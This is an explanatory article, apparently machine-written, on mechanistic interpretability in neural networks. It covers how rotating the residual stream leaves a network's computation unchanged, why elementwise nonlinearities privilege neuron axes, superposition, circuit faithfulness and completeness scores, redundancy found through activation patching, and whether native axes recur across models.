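# Computation that can be found in pieces but is spread across a neural network's own coordinates, and what a change of basis does for interpretability

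## What are a network's native coordinates, and what does changing them do?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate lists of numbers, called activation vectors. Each number is the value of one unit. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use these vectors, and the weights that connect them, to try to recover the algorithm that a trained network runs. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Chris Olah, 2022) compares this task to reverse engineering a compiled program. The weights correspond to the program's instructions and the activations to its memory, and the engineer has to work out how that memory divides into variables.

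Researchers can often show which layer, or which component of a layer, carries out one part of a behaviour such as matching a verb to its subject. A computation is locally identifiable if someone can find and measure each of its parts, at a given place in the network or on a given input. Within that place, the part is often diffuse, meaning that hundreds or thousands of units each contribute a little. Some of this comes from superposition, the storage of more features (properties of the input that the network represents) than a vector has dimensions. How diffuse the part is also depends on the axes used to describe the vectors, and along some other axes it may involve only a few coordinates.

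### The vectors inside a transformer layer

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector of d numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector to which every later block adds its output. Each layer has two blocks, an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Write r for the stream, a for what the attention block adds and m for what the MLP block adds. Layer i then computes

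r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i).

The attention block consists of heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the stream at each token by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares queries with keys to get a set of weights, called the attention pattern, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the tokens' values. An output matrix then maps the sum back to d numbers. Heads are how information moves from one token to another, and each head's channel is narrow, often 64 or 128 dimensions (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

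The MLP block works on each token separately. A matrix W_in expands the stream into a longer vector, typically four times as long. A nonlinear function then acts on each entry by itself, and a second matrix W_out brings the result back to d numbers. (Many recent models use a gated version, which multiplies the stream by two matrices, applies the nonlinearity to one of the results, and then multiplies the two together entry by entry.) The values just before W_out are the MLP activations, and the units that hold them are neurons in the strict sense. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" more loosely, for any direction along a coordinate axis, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. That includes the coordinates of the MLP output m, which is a different vector from the MLP activations because W_out has mixed all the neurons' values into the coordinates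 of the stream.

Writing any vector as a list of numbers takes a basis, meaning a set of axes. The native basis is the one in which the network stores the vector, with one axis per unit. Any other d independent directions would do as well, and a change of basis describes the same vectors along such a set. A rotation is the kind of change that keeps all lengths and angles. As a matrix R it satisfies RᵀR = I, so its transpose undoes it. A two-dimensional example will serve for the rest of the argument:

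R = (1/√2) [[1, 1], [1, −1]].

The new first coordinate is the sum of the old two, divided by √2, and the new second coordinate is their difference, divided by √2. The vector x = (1, −1) becomes R x = (0, √2). Its length is still √2, but one axis now carries all of it. (Strictly, this R also flips the plane over. People in the field call such matrices rotations anyway, and *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) is candid about doing so.)

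Olah gives an example of when a rotation might be useful. A word's vector could have one direction for singular against plural and another for large against small, neither along an axis, and a rotation could align each with an axis. A feature that points in a random direction looks spread out in the native basis. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, estimate that it puts about 1/√d of its magnitude on each of the d coordinates. In the model they studied, d is 1,280, so that is under 3 per cent.

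### Why the residual stream can turn freely

Take one matrix W that multiplies a vector x. Since RᵀR = I,

W x = (W Rᵀ)(R x).

If R is orthogonal, replacing x with R x and W with W Rᵀ leaves the product W x unchanged. In a transformer, this change has to be made across the whole network at once, because every block shares the residual stream. *ARO* (2026) multiplies matrices that write to the stream by R on the left, and matrices that read from it by Rᵀ on the right.

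Following one vector through the network shows why nothing else changes. The rotated embedding starts the stream at R r. The MLP's new reading matrix, W_in Rᵀ, maps R r to W_in r, which is the same input the nonlinearity received before, so every neuron keeps its old value. The new writing matrix, R W_out, then adds R m to the stream. Because R r + R m = R(r + m), the result is the old stream rotated, and the Rᵀ in the next block cancels the rotation again. The unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into a score (a logit) for each possible next token, also cancels the rotation, so the logits stay the same.

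Elhage and colleagues drew this conclusion in 2021, and Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved it in *SliceGPT* under the name "computational invariance". It also holds closely in practice, despite rounding error. When Elhage, Lasenby and Olah multiplied a random rotation into the matrices of a trained model, its test loss of about 3.02 nats changed by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds.

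Matrices alone would allow any invertible change of basis S, including stretches, because (M S⁻¹)(S x) = M x, a fact that *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) uses. Normalisation, which rescales the stream before it enters a block, restricts the choice to rotations. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which depends only on the vector's length. A rotation R preserves length, so RMSNorm(R x) = R RMSNorm(x). The derivation in *GLF-Q* (2026) shows that this still holds with the small constant that implementations add under the square root.

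RMSNorm usually multiplies each normalised coordinate by its own learned gain, and unequal gains do not commute with a general rotation. Moving the gains into the next matrix leaves a normalisation step that commutes with rotation exactly. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) finds that if the gains stay in place and no two coordinates have the same gains, the only orthogonal changes of basis that remain exact are those that reorder the axes and flip their signs.

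The other obstacle is LayerNorm, a normalisation that also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. The vector (1, −1) has mean 0 and its rotated version (0, √2) has mean 1/√2, so the subtraction changes only the rotated vector. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this centring as singling out the all-ones direction. But subtracting a mean is a linear map, so Ashkboos and colleagues fold it into the embedding and the matrices that write to the stream. They also fold the gains into the matrices that read from the stream, which leaves plain RMSNorm.

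Engineers rely on all this to compress language models, and two of their methods rotate the stream for opposite purposes. In SliceGPT, Ashkboos and colleagues rotate it onto its principal components, the axes along which the activations vary most. They then delete the last coordinates, which hold little of the variation, together with the matching rows and columns of the weights. This removed up to 25 per cent of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99 per cent of its zero-shot task performance. Quantisation, the storage of numbers at low precision, works better when the activations are spread evenly, because a few very large coordinates make the rounding less accurate for the rest. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) therefore spreads the outliers over all coordinates with a randomised Hadamard matrix, whose two-dimensional building block is the R above. With weights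 and activations at 4 bits, Llama-2 70B again kept 99 per cent of its zero-shot performance. Before any deletion or rounding, both rotated networks compute what the original computed, but the first concentrates its activations on a few axes and the second spreads them roughly evenly. How concentrated the stream looks in a single basis is therefore not a property of the function alone.

### What an elementwise nonlinearity rules out

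Nothing in that argument required R to pass through the MLP's nonlinearity, and in general R cannot. ReLU, the simplest common choice, keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero, coordinate by coordinate. With the same R and x = (1, −1), rotating first gives

ReLU(R x) = ReLU(0, √2) = (0, √2),

while applying ReLU first gives ReLU(x) = (1, 0) and then

R ReLU(x) = (1/√2, 1/√2).

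The two results differ even in length, and for this R no correction applied after the ReLU can repair the mismatch. ReLU maps both (0, 1) and (−1, 1) to (0, 1). If R acts on them first, ReLU gives (1/√2, 0) and (0, 0). A correction would therefore have to return two different answers for the same input, (0, 1), which no function can do.

Some invertible maps applied before a nonlinearity have an equivalent invertible map after it, and *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out which ones. For ReLU, these maps reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number, while for the sigmoid they only reorder them. *Relative Representations* (2024) similarly describes the maps for GELU, which is common in transformers, as a permutation times a diagonal matrix. For ReLU, the set of permitted maps is also enough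 to recover the neuron axes, up to scale and sign.

Godfrey and colleagues tested the prediction on a small image classifier with about 87 per cent accuracy. They applied a transformation just before a ReLU, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. The loss of accuracy was significantly smaller after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation. The same constraint applies to QuaRot. Rotating the residual stream adds no computation at run time, because the weights absorb the rotation. To rotate the MLP activations, however, Ashkboos and colleagues have to add an operation that the network performs on every token after the nonlinearity.

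A privileged basis is one whose axes the architecture or the training treats differently from other directions. MLP activations have a privileged basis by construction, and the residual stream does not once its normalisation is folded away. Elhage and colleagues also classify tokens and attention patterns as having a privileged basis, and queries, keys and values as not having one. The classification of queries and keys is less clear in newer models, because many apply a position encoding directly to those vectors, which stops the neighbouring weights from absorbing a rotation.

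A researcher can still describe MLP activations along axes other than the privileged ones, but the nonlinearity then no longer acts on one coordinate at a time. A privileged axis also doesn't have to mean anything to a human reader. Olah offers the analogy of a processor whose operations act on bytes, which encourages programs to keep related information within a byte, and he concedes in the same note that many neurons are hard to interpret individually. Researchers have to measure whether features line up with neurons in practice, and whether training gives the residual axes a role that the architecture does not.

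### Circuits and their scores

Researchers need a way to decide which units count before they can say whether a computation occupies few or many. A circuit is a small set of units and connections that researchers claim accounts for a behaviour. The units can be as large as attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how the language model GPT-2 small picks the right name in sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to", using a circuit of 26 attention heads in 7 classes. The units can also be single neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) divide the network even more finely, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes.

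Ablation tests such a claim by replacing a unit's value with zero, or with its average over a dataset, and measuring what the network then does worse. Using zero is simpler, but it can put later layers in a state that never occurs in normal operation. Marks and colleagues use averages, computed separately for each token position.

Let m measure the behaviour, averaged over a dataset. For a prompt like "The parents", Arora and colleagues take the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Write m(M) for the intact network, m(∅) for the network with every unit ablated, m(C) for the network with everything outside the circuit C ablated, and m(M∖C) for the network with only the circuit ablated. Then

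faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

The ideal faithfulness is 1 and the ideal completeness is 0. Despite the name, a high completeness score is bad, because it means the network still produces the behaviour without the circuit. Both scores are necessary. For example, if a network contains two copies of a mechanism and either copy suffices, a circuit made of one copy scores 1 for faithfulness but also close to 1 for completeness.

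Faithfulness scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, a 2026 paper, reports, for example, a score of −0.85 for a GPT-2 circuit on Wang and colleagues' name task. The circuit was tested on three-person prompts, the same kind used to find it. On its own, it did worse than the fully ablated baseline.

A small example shows how the scores depend on the axes. Suppose the last vector before the output is x = (1, −1), m is its first coordinate minus its second, and ablating a coordinate sets it to zero. Then m(M) = 2 and m(∅) = 0. A circuit made of the first coordinate alone leaves (1, 0), so m = 1 and its faithfulness is 1/2. Ablating that circuit leaves (0, −1), so m is again 1 and its completeness is also 1/2. The second coordinate alone gets the same scores, and only a circuit containing both coordinates has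 faithfulness 1 and completeness 0.

After the rotation, the vector becomes (0, √2), and the same readout becomes √2 times the new second coordinate, which is still 2. That coordinate alone has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. The circuit has shrunk from two nodes to one, even though the network's outputs are identical. This happens because setting a coordinate to zero intervenes along an axis, and the rotation changed the axes.

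## How can each piece of a computation be found while the whole stays spread out?

A researcher who claims to have localised a computation could mean any of four things. The computation may happen at one place in the architecture, such as a layer or an attention head. It may involve only a few units on a particular input, though other inputs may involve different ones. It may depend on a variable that lies along a single coordinate axis. Or a part may be necessary, meaning that the behaviour fails without it.

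None of these senses of "local" implies any of the others. Four imaginary networks prove this, because each is local in one sense and not in the rest. The first adds up thousands of equal contributions within a single layer on every input, so the computation has a definite location, but no single unit matters much. The second uses a different hundred units for each input, scattered over many layers and backed up by spares. The third keeps a variable on one axis of the residual stream and a duplicate on a second axis, and thousands of neurons in later layers use it on every input. The fourth needs a thousand units, spread over ten layers, to all be in the right state on every input. Each of those units is necessary, but no single coordinate determines the outcome.

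### One variable across 4,096 units

The case of thousands of equal contributions is simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose a layer writes a number z into a vector of 4,096 units along a direction u of length 1, so that unit i holds x_i = z u_i. A later layer recovers z with the readout

Σ u_i x_i = z Σ u_i² = z.

The squares u_i² add up to 1, and unit i contributes the fraction u_i² of the readout, so zeroing that unit removes exactly that fraction. If u is uniform, every entry is 1/64 and every unit contributes 1/4,096 of the readout, or about 0.024 per cent. A researcher can still find every piece and measure it without error, but no single unit is important, and zeroing half of them leaves half the signal in place.

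A rotation R whose first row is u makes the first new coordinate Σ u_i x_i, which is z. All the others are zero, because their rows are at right angles to u. If the vector is the residual stream, this rotation leaves the network's outputs the same. Zeroing the first new coordinate removes the whole signal, while zeroing any of the other 4,095 removes nothing. No native unit is necessary to the readout but one rotated coordinate is, so even necessity depends on the axes.

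A single number can summarise how spread out the shares are:

effective number of units = 1 / Σ u_i⁴.

For the uniform direction, the sum is 4,096 × (1/4,096)² = 1/4,096, so the effective number is 4,096. After the rotation it is 1. If you draw two units at random, each with probability equal to its share, Σ u_i⁴ is the chance of drawing the same unit twice. The effective number is usually called the participation ratio, and *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) applies the same formula to the shares of power that a small network puts on different frequencies. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) explains that physicists use the ratio's reciprocal to distinguish a quantum state that extends over a whole system from one concentrated on a few sites.

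For a direction chosen at random, the average of Σ u_i⁴ is 3/(d + 2), which gives an effective number of about 1,366 when d is 4,096. So even a random direction appears to occupy a third of the layer. The measure can also be misleading because large shares dominate it. If one unit carries half the signal and the other 4,095 divide the rest equally, the effective number is about 4, but the top four units together carry barely more than half the signal.

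Real activations contain other things besides z. If z has variance 1 and every unit also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the full readout explains 99% of z's variance (R² = 0.99), while a single unit explains about 2%. Someone who tested units one at a time might conclude that the layer hardly represents z. The rotated coordinate also explains 99%, because equal, independent noise has the same size along every direction.

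The calculation assumed that the later layer reads along the same direction u. If it reads along some other direction v, unit i contributes u_i v_i z. A unit with a large u_i then contributes nothing if v_i is zero, and contributions of opposite sign can cancel. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar effect. It uses a probe, a simple model trained to predict a property from activations, and removes the probe's direction from the residual stream at layer 20. This changed the model's behaviour on 18.1 per cent of statements. A sparse autoencoder describes the same activations with 16,384 features. Ablating the 16 features best aligned with the direction changed behaviour on 6.8 per cent of statements. Ablating 16 features that were aligned and also had a large gradient, meaning that the output was sensitive to them, changed it on 12.1 per cent, and ablating 16 random features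 changed it on 0.7 per cent. Alignment corresponds to u_i and the gradient to v_i, and a feature needs both to have a large effect on behaviour.

### Few units per input, most of the layer over many inputs

In the linear example, every input uses the same units. A layer can also be spread out because different inputs use different units. Suppose a layer has 10,000 units and each input uses 100 of them, chosen at random. The probability that one input doesn't use a given unit is 0.99, and the probability that none of 1,000 inputs uses it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. After 1,000 inputs, an average of about 0.43 units remain unused. After only 100 inputs, about 6,300 units have been used.

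If the units used by an input have equal shares, the effective number is 100 for each input. Averaged over many inputs, each unit's share is 1/10,000, so the effective number for the averaged shares is 10,000. Both figures are correct, so one person can show a small circuit for every input and another can show that the behaviour involves the whole layer without disagreeing about any measurement.

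A rotation may not help here. The 4,096 units of the linear example all carried one number, so their activity needed only one dimension. But if the activation vectors for many inputs span all 10,000 dimensions, no choice of axes can fit all of them into fewer coordinates.

Trained networks behave somewhat like this. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) found that in T5-Base, a language model with ReLU neurons, only 2.7 per cent of MLP activations were nonzero on average. Permanently inactive neurons didn't explain the figure. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (Wild and Anderson, 2024) counted active units at several scales in a six-layer model with 32,768 neurons per layer.

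| Layer | Active on one token | Active somewhere in 512 tokens | Active somewhere in 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| Second | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| Last | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% |

The last layer comes close to the random model over 8,192 tokens, but it gets there much more slowly. A single sequence of 512 tokens left 42 per cent of the units unused, although it would almost certainly have used every unit if each token drew its 3 per cent at random. Tokens from the same text must therefore share many units.

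The first layer is the exception. Its count had almost stopped rising by 512 tokens, at about 12 per cent of its units, because most of the rest had stopped activating during training. The network didn't need these units. At step 50,000 of a million, Wild and Anderson permanently disabled every unit in the network that was inactive on the current batch, roughly 30 per cent of the total. This made no statistical difference to accuracy over the rest of training. When they disabled the same fraction at random, performance collapsed.

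Engineers run into the same effect when they try to speed up a model by skipping its inactive neurons. Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues point out in *Polar Sparsity* (2025) that skipping them works for one sequence but not for a large batch, because the hardware has to compute any neuron that is active for at least one sequence. In the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, this combined set of neurons grew with batch size, most of all in the deeper layers. Early layers, where a token activates under 1 per cent of neurons on average, stayed sparse.

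All these counts depend on ReLU, which outputs exact zeros. Most recent models use smoother functions that give denser activations, as Shrestha and colleagues note, so the count depends on the threshold below which values are ignored. A nonzero neuron may also have no effect on the behaviour under study, so circuits found by ablation can be much smaller than the set of active neurons. For language models, circuit sizes have to be measured directly.

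Erramilli (2026) warns in *Mechanistic Tomography* that averaging a component's effect over varied prompts can blend several mechanisms into a result that describes none of them accurately. A circuit that looks diffuse on a large dataset may be one diffuse mechanism or several compact ones, and finding out which requires analyzing individual inputs or groups of similar ones.

### More features than axes

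Superposition is another reason why features don't line up with units, and it differs from a rotation in an important way. A rotation can always bring two features at right angles back onto the axes of a plane, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates with a turn of 45 degrees. Now put three features in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), f₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

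A rotation keeps the three feature vectors 120 degrees apart. The axes are 90 degrees apart, so once one feature lies along an axis, each of the others is 30 degrees from the nearest axis. An invertible linear map that can stretch the plane can align two features with the axes, sending f₁ to (1, 0) and f₂ to (0, 1), but because the three vectors add up to zero, it must then send f₃ to (−1, −1). A plane has two axes and the features lie along three different lines, so any change of basis leaves at least one feature spread over both coordinates.

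The network can still use all three features. If only f₁ is present, with strength a, the dot products of the activation vector with the three directions are a, −a/2 and −a/2. ReLU sets the negative values to 0, leaving a, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths. If f₁ and f₂ are both present with strength 1, the outputs after ReLU are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so each feature that is present comes out at half its true strength. If all three are present equally, they cancel and every output is 0. Superposition therefore works well when features seldom occur together.

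*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small ReLU networks learn such arrangements in training, including triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, but says it is very unclear how far this generalises to real networks. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes superposition from the observation it is meant to explain, polysemanticity, in which many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A model with 10,000 dimensions that represents only ten features could have polysemantic neurons without superposition, and a linear transformation might recover all ten features. If the model represents a million features, no orthogonal transformation can give each its own axis. The essay acknowledges that it has no demonstration of the ten-feature case in a real model, and says superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity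 researchers see.

People also call representations "distributed" when they don't involve superposition. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) discusses examples by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe in which on-or-off neurons represent coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes, there are sixteen possible objects. A local code gives each object its own neuron, so it needs sixteen neurons. A compositional code has a neuron for each colour and each shape, so it needs eight, and a green square turns on two of them. A dense code numbers the objects in binary, so it needs only four neurons, but any of them may be on for objects that have nothing in common.

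The compositional code spreads a green square over two neurons because the object has two properties, colour and shape. Each neuron has a clear meaning, so no change of basis is needed. An axis for "green square" would simplify the representation of that object but complicate those of green circles and red squares. In the dense code, which Olah calls maximal superposition, a later neuron generally can't pick out a colour or a shape by adding up its inputs with fixed weights.

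The compositional code limits which groups of objects a later neuron can pick out with a weighted sum. With one neuron per object, a later neuron can easily respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles. With separate neurons for colours and shapes, each pair turns on the same four neurons in total, so any weighted sum gives both pairs the same combined score and can't favour one over the other.

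Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same space. A set of m on/off neurons has 2^m states. If n features can occur in any combination, the code has to distinguish 2^n cases, so n can't exceed m. If only one feature occurs at a time, up to 2^m features fit, although a later layer then needs a nonlinearity to tell them apart. Most real features can combine, but only a few are present at once, which leaves room for some superposition. Olah also mentions a "trivial" third kind of distributed representation, a rotated version of a non-distributed one, and sets it aside because rotation doesn't change the geometry. That is reasonable when discussing what a network can represent, but the rotation matters to a researcher who measures neurons one at a time, because all three kinds look like diffuse activity.

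### Parts that can be found but aren't needed

Removing a part may not reveal what it contributes if another part can replace it. In activation patching, researchers run the network on a normal input and a corrupted one, then copy a component's value from one run into the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of a component C that depends on two others, A and B. If C is active when either A or B is active, corrupting only one of them in the normal run has no effect, because the other still works, but restoring either one in the corrupted run does have an effect. If C needs both A and B, corrupting either one has an effect, but restoring only one does not. Whether a part looks important can therefore depend on which run the value is copied from.

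GPT-2 small has an arrangement of the first sort. Wang and colleagues traced its ability to pick the right name to 26 heads. Three of these are mainly responsible for writing the name, and eight more serve as backups. Erramilli replaced these heads' outputs with averages and measured how far the model's preference for the right name fell, in logits. Replacing the three main heads lowered it by 0.463, replacing the backups lowered it by 0.350, and replacing both groups lowered it by 1.869, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. The total can't be divided into shares as in the linear example, because what one group contributes depends on whether the other is present.

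*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough example. It studies AION-1, a model with about 300 million parameters and an encoder of 12 blocks with 12 attention heads each. A small network trained on AION-1's output estimates a galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light that indicates distance. The estimates reach an R² of 0.869 with brightness measurements alone and 0.931 when an image of the galaxy is added.

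The image's contribution can be located in the network's first block. When Zhang and colleagues gave each galaxy another galaxy's image, R² fell to −0.13, worse than guessing the average every time. Restoring only the first block's contribution brought R² back to the full 0.931. Corrupting only that contribution in an otherwise normal run lowered R² to −0.11. No other block was both necessary and sufficient by itself.

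The model uses a galaxy's spatial extent, measured by how much of its light falls outside a small aperture, to estimate redshift. Replacing the images with a compact, point-like source of the same brightness lowered the R² of the redshift estimates to 0.556, and the loss was greatest for the most extended galaxies. A linear probe on Head 1 in the first block predicted spatial extent with an R² of 0.767, against 0.643 for the next best head, which suggested that the model computes it there. But zeroing Head 1 changed the R² of the redshift estimates by less than 0.002, even within groups of galaxies of similar extent.

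Head 1 is the best single place to find spatial extent, but removing it has little effect on the model because the other heads carry much the same information. A probe on the remaining eleven heads reached 0.771, slightly more than Head 1 by itself, and a probe on all twelve reached 0.891. The scores for Head 1 and the other eleven add up to far more than 0.891, so most of the information in Head 1 is also available elsewhere.

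Zhang and colleagues then removed a direction instead of a head. They erased spatial extent from the first block's output so that no linear probe could recover it from the average over tokens, and R² dropped from 0.903 to 0. After the next block's attention step it returned to 0.909, against 0.912 in the untouched model. The information may have survived in another form in individual tokens, because the erasure is guaranteed only for their plain average and attention weights tokens unequally. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the model recomputes the old representation or builds a different one. Either way, the replacement is imperfect. At the end of the encoder, a probe for redshift scored 0.865 after the erasure, compared with 0.908 after a control erasure and 0.918 with none.

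Head 3 of the same block is almost the reverse. It was the worst of the twelve at predicting spatial extent, and it predicted the amount of dust in a galaxy only weakly, with an R² of 0.264. But zeroing it lowered the redshift R² by 0.052, while zeroing any other head in the block lowered it by no more than 0.003. With the other eleven heads fixed at their averages, the redshift R² was still 0.928. None of the astrophysical operations that Zhang and colleagues tested explains what Head 3 computes. The block's contribution to the redshift estimates is concentrated in this one head, but the head's effect is spread across the image tokens, since no region they tried accounted for more than 41.9 per cent of it.

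In other models too, being able to decode a variable with a probe reveals little about whether or where the network uses it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained probes for three variables in models that process nested brackets: the depth of nesting, the distance between brackets in the nesting structure, and the bracket currently on top of the stack. The probes could decode all three, but removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect, while blocking attention to the top bracket ruined performance. In Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a probe was perfectly accurate at each of the 32 layers, but intervening had its largest effect at one early layer.

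### One conjunction in two sets of variables

How parts appear to combine can also depend on the variables a researcher starts from. Erramilli tested this with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into a working transformer and labels the coordinates that hold the program's variables, so the correct answer is known in advance. Two of the programs detect the letter A followed by the letter B in sequences made of A, B and C. Erramilli ran them on all 243 possible sequences and described the result in two bases. The native basis includes every compiled variable, including a finished detector for "A then B". The restricted basis contains only what is available before the network forms the conjunction, such as the current letter and the previous one.

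An additive model, which sums a separate contribution from each coordinate, predicted the detector perfectly on held-out data in the native basis. In the restricted basis, it explained only about half of the variance. When Erramilli allowed products of pairs of coordinates, the fit became perfect again, and the model selected the right product, "previous letter is A" times "current letter is B".

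Simple algebra shows where the half comes from. Let p be 1 if the previous letter is A and q be 1 if the current letter is B, and otherwise let them be 0. Each has mean 1/3 if the letters are equally likely. Writing p′ and q′ for the deviations from that mean,

pq = 1/9 + p′/3 + q′/3 + p′q′.

If the letters are independent, the two middle terms together have variance 4/81, and so does the product p′q′. An additive model can capture the variance from the middle terms but none from the product, however much data it is given.

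Erramilli also checked that the network uses the detector. Ablating the coordinates that hold it, just before the output, reduced the output's R² from 1.00 to about −0.05 in one program and −0.51 in the other. The −0.51 exaggerates the damage, because that program stores "true" and "false" on separate coordinates, and setting both to zero creates a state that never occurs in normal operation. Replacing the detector with a version built from additive terms restored the R² to only about 0.55, while a version that included the product restored it to 1.00. In the program that fell to −0.51, the additive version still matched the detector's coordinates with an R² of 0.93, mostly because it got the common negative cases right. It missed the rare positive cases that matter to the output.

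Erramilli calls both of these "bases", but no rotation turns one into the other. Rotating the full set of coordinates keeps an additive readout additive, because a weighted sum of the old coordinates is also a weighted sum of the new ones. The restricted basis needs a product because it leaves out the finished detector, which the network computes from the earlier variables with a nonlinear step. Rotating the residual stream can align a variable the network has already computed with a single axis, but it can't create a conjunction the network hasn't computed yet.

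## Do the native coordinates carry meaning of their own?

The residual stream can be rotated without changing what the network computes, provided the weights are adjusted to match, but every trained network stores its stream along one particular set of axes. If training favors some axes over others, methods that ignore those axes miss part of what the network has learned. Otherwise, a single coordinate of the stream is no more informative than a random direction, and there is no point in studying it by itself.

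The case for ignoring the axes is that a rotation can make a true statement about coordinate 17 false without changing what the network does. On this view, an interpretability tool should give the same description of the original network and the rotated copy. Tools that compare activation vectors by their distances or inner products do this automatically. A probe direction also still works if it is rotated along with the residual stream. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* sets a weaker requirement, that any claim about numbered coordinates pass an audit. The auditor relabels the coordinates without changing the network's behaviour, then checks that the claim changes to match the new labels and that reversing the relabelling restores the original claim.

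The invariance argument correctly shows that rotated copies of a network compute the same thing, but training may still reach some of those copies far more often than others. Similarly, people whose organs are a mirror image of the usual arrangement can live normal lives, yet nearly everyone's heart is on the left. The argument is therefore compatible with the opposing position, that the architecture and the optimiser favour some axes.

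de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, argue that the truth lies between the two. They also separate two claims that people often run together. One is that an axis recurs, so that independently trained networks end up with similar ones. The other is that an axis has content, meaning that it lines up with a property a person can name, such as grammatical number. An axis could recur without anyone being able to name what it tracks. Polysemanticity doesn't rule out either claim, because a unit that responds to several things may still track one of them better than a random mixture of all the units would.

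### How an optimiser can prefer some axes

The first evidence about the residual stream concerned the size of the values in its native coordinates, not their recurrence or content. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah reported in 2023 that a few native coordinates of trained transformers take much larger values than the rest, a pattern that a random rotation would remove by spreading the large values across many coordinates. They ruled out LayerNorm and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as causes, and tentatively attributed the pattern to Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models. Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus made the same claim in the title of a 2024 LessWrong post, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*.

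Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Adam also divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. Suppose a neuron writes to two residual coordinates, and the gradients on its two output weights are (3, 1). With learning rate η, plain gradient descent takes the step −η(3, 1). If the same network trains in coordinates rotated by the R of the earlier examples, the gradient is (4/√2, 2/√2). Rotating the resulting step back gives −η(3, 1), so the choice of axes doesn't change the step that plain gradient descent takes.

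Adam's first step divides each gradient by its own size, which leaves only the sign. Both gradients are positive in the original coordinates and in the rotated ones, so Adam takes the step −η(1, 1) in either case. Rotating the second of these steps back to the original coordinates gives −η(√2, 0), which changes only what the neuron writes to the first coordinate instead of changing both equally. Adam can therefore favour some axes over others, although a coordinate with unusually large values need not mean anything.

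### Matching axes across twelve models

De Varda and colleagues test for recurrence and content with a single procedure. They use twelve models from six families, with 124 million to about 3 billion parameters. Nine are transformers, and three are Mamba models, which have a different architecture. For each sentence, they average the residual stream over all tokens except the first, and except the last when it is punctuation or a special token. They exclude these tokens because their activations were orders of magnitude larger and inflated the results.

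Let X hold one model's activations on a set of sentences and Y the activations of another system on the same sentences. On a training split, the procedure pairs each unit j of Y with the unit i(j) of X that correlates with it most strongly, positively or negatively. The score is the average correlation of these pairs on held-out sentences:

score = (1/d_Y) Σ_j s_j corr(X_i(j), Y_j),

where d_Y is the number of units in Y and s_j is the sign of the training correlation. De Varda and colleagues then rotate X and repeat the matching. Suppose X has two independent coordinates with equal variance and the target is a copy of the first. The native score is 1. After the rotation R, each new coordinate mixes the two equally and correlates with the target at only 1/√2, or 0.71. If the native axes were arbitrary, a random rotation would leave the score the same on average.

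They also search for the rotation with the highest score, using gradient descent that starts from the native axes. If the native axes already matched the target as well as possible, this search would find no improvement.

The recurrence test compared Pythia-160M with each of the other eleven models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed. The average score was 0.27 in the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a gap of 0.021 before rounding (95 per cent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). The native axes scored higher in all twelve pairs, and the score fell steadily as the rotation grew from none to fully random. The two Pythia models matched each other best, at 0.30, but their gap between native and rotated axes was about the same size as in the other pairs. The best rotation scored far higher than the native axes in every comparison.

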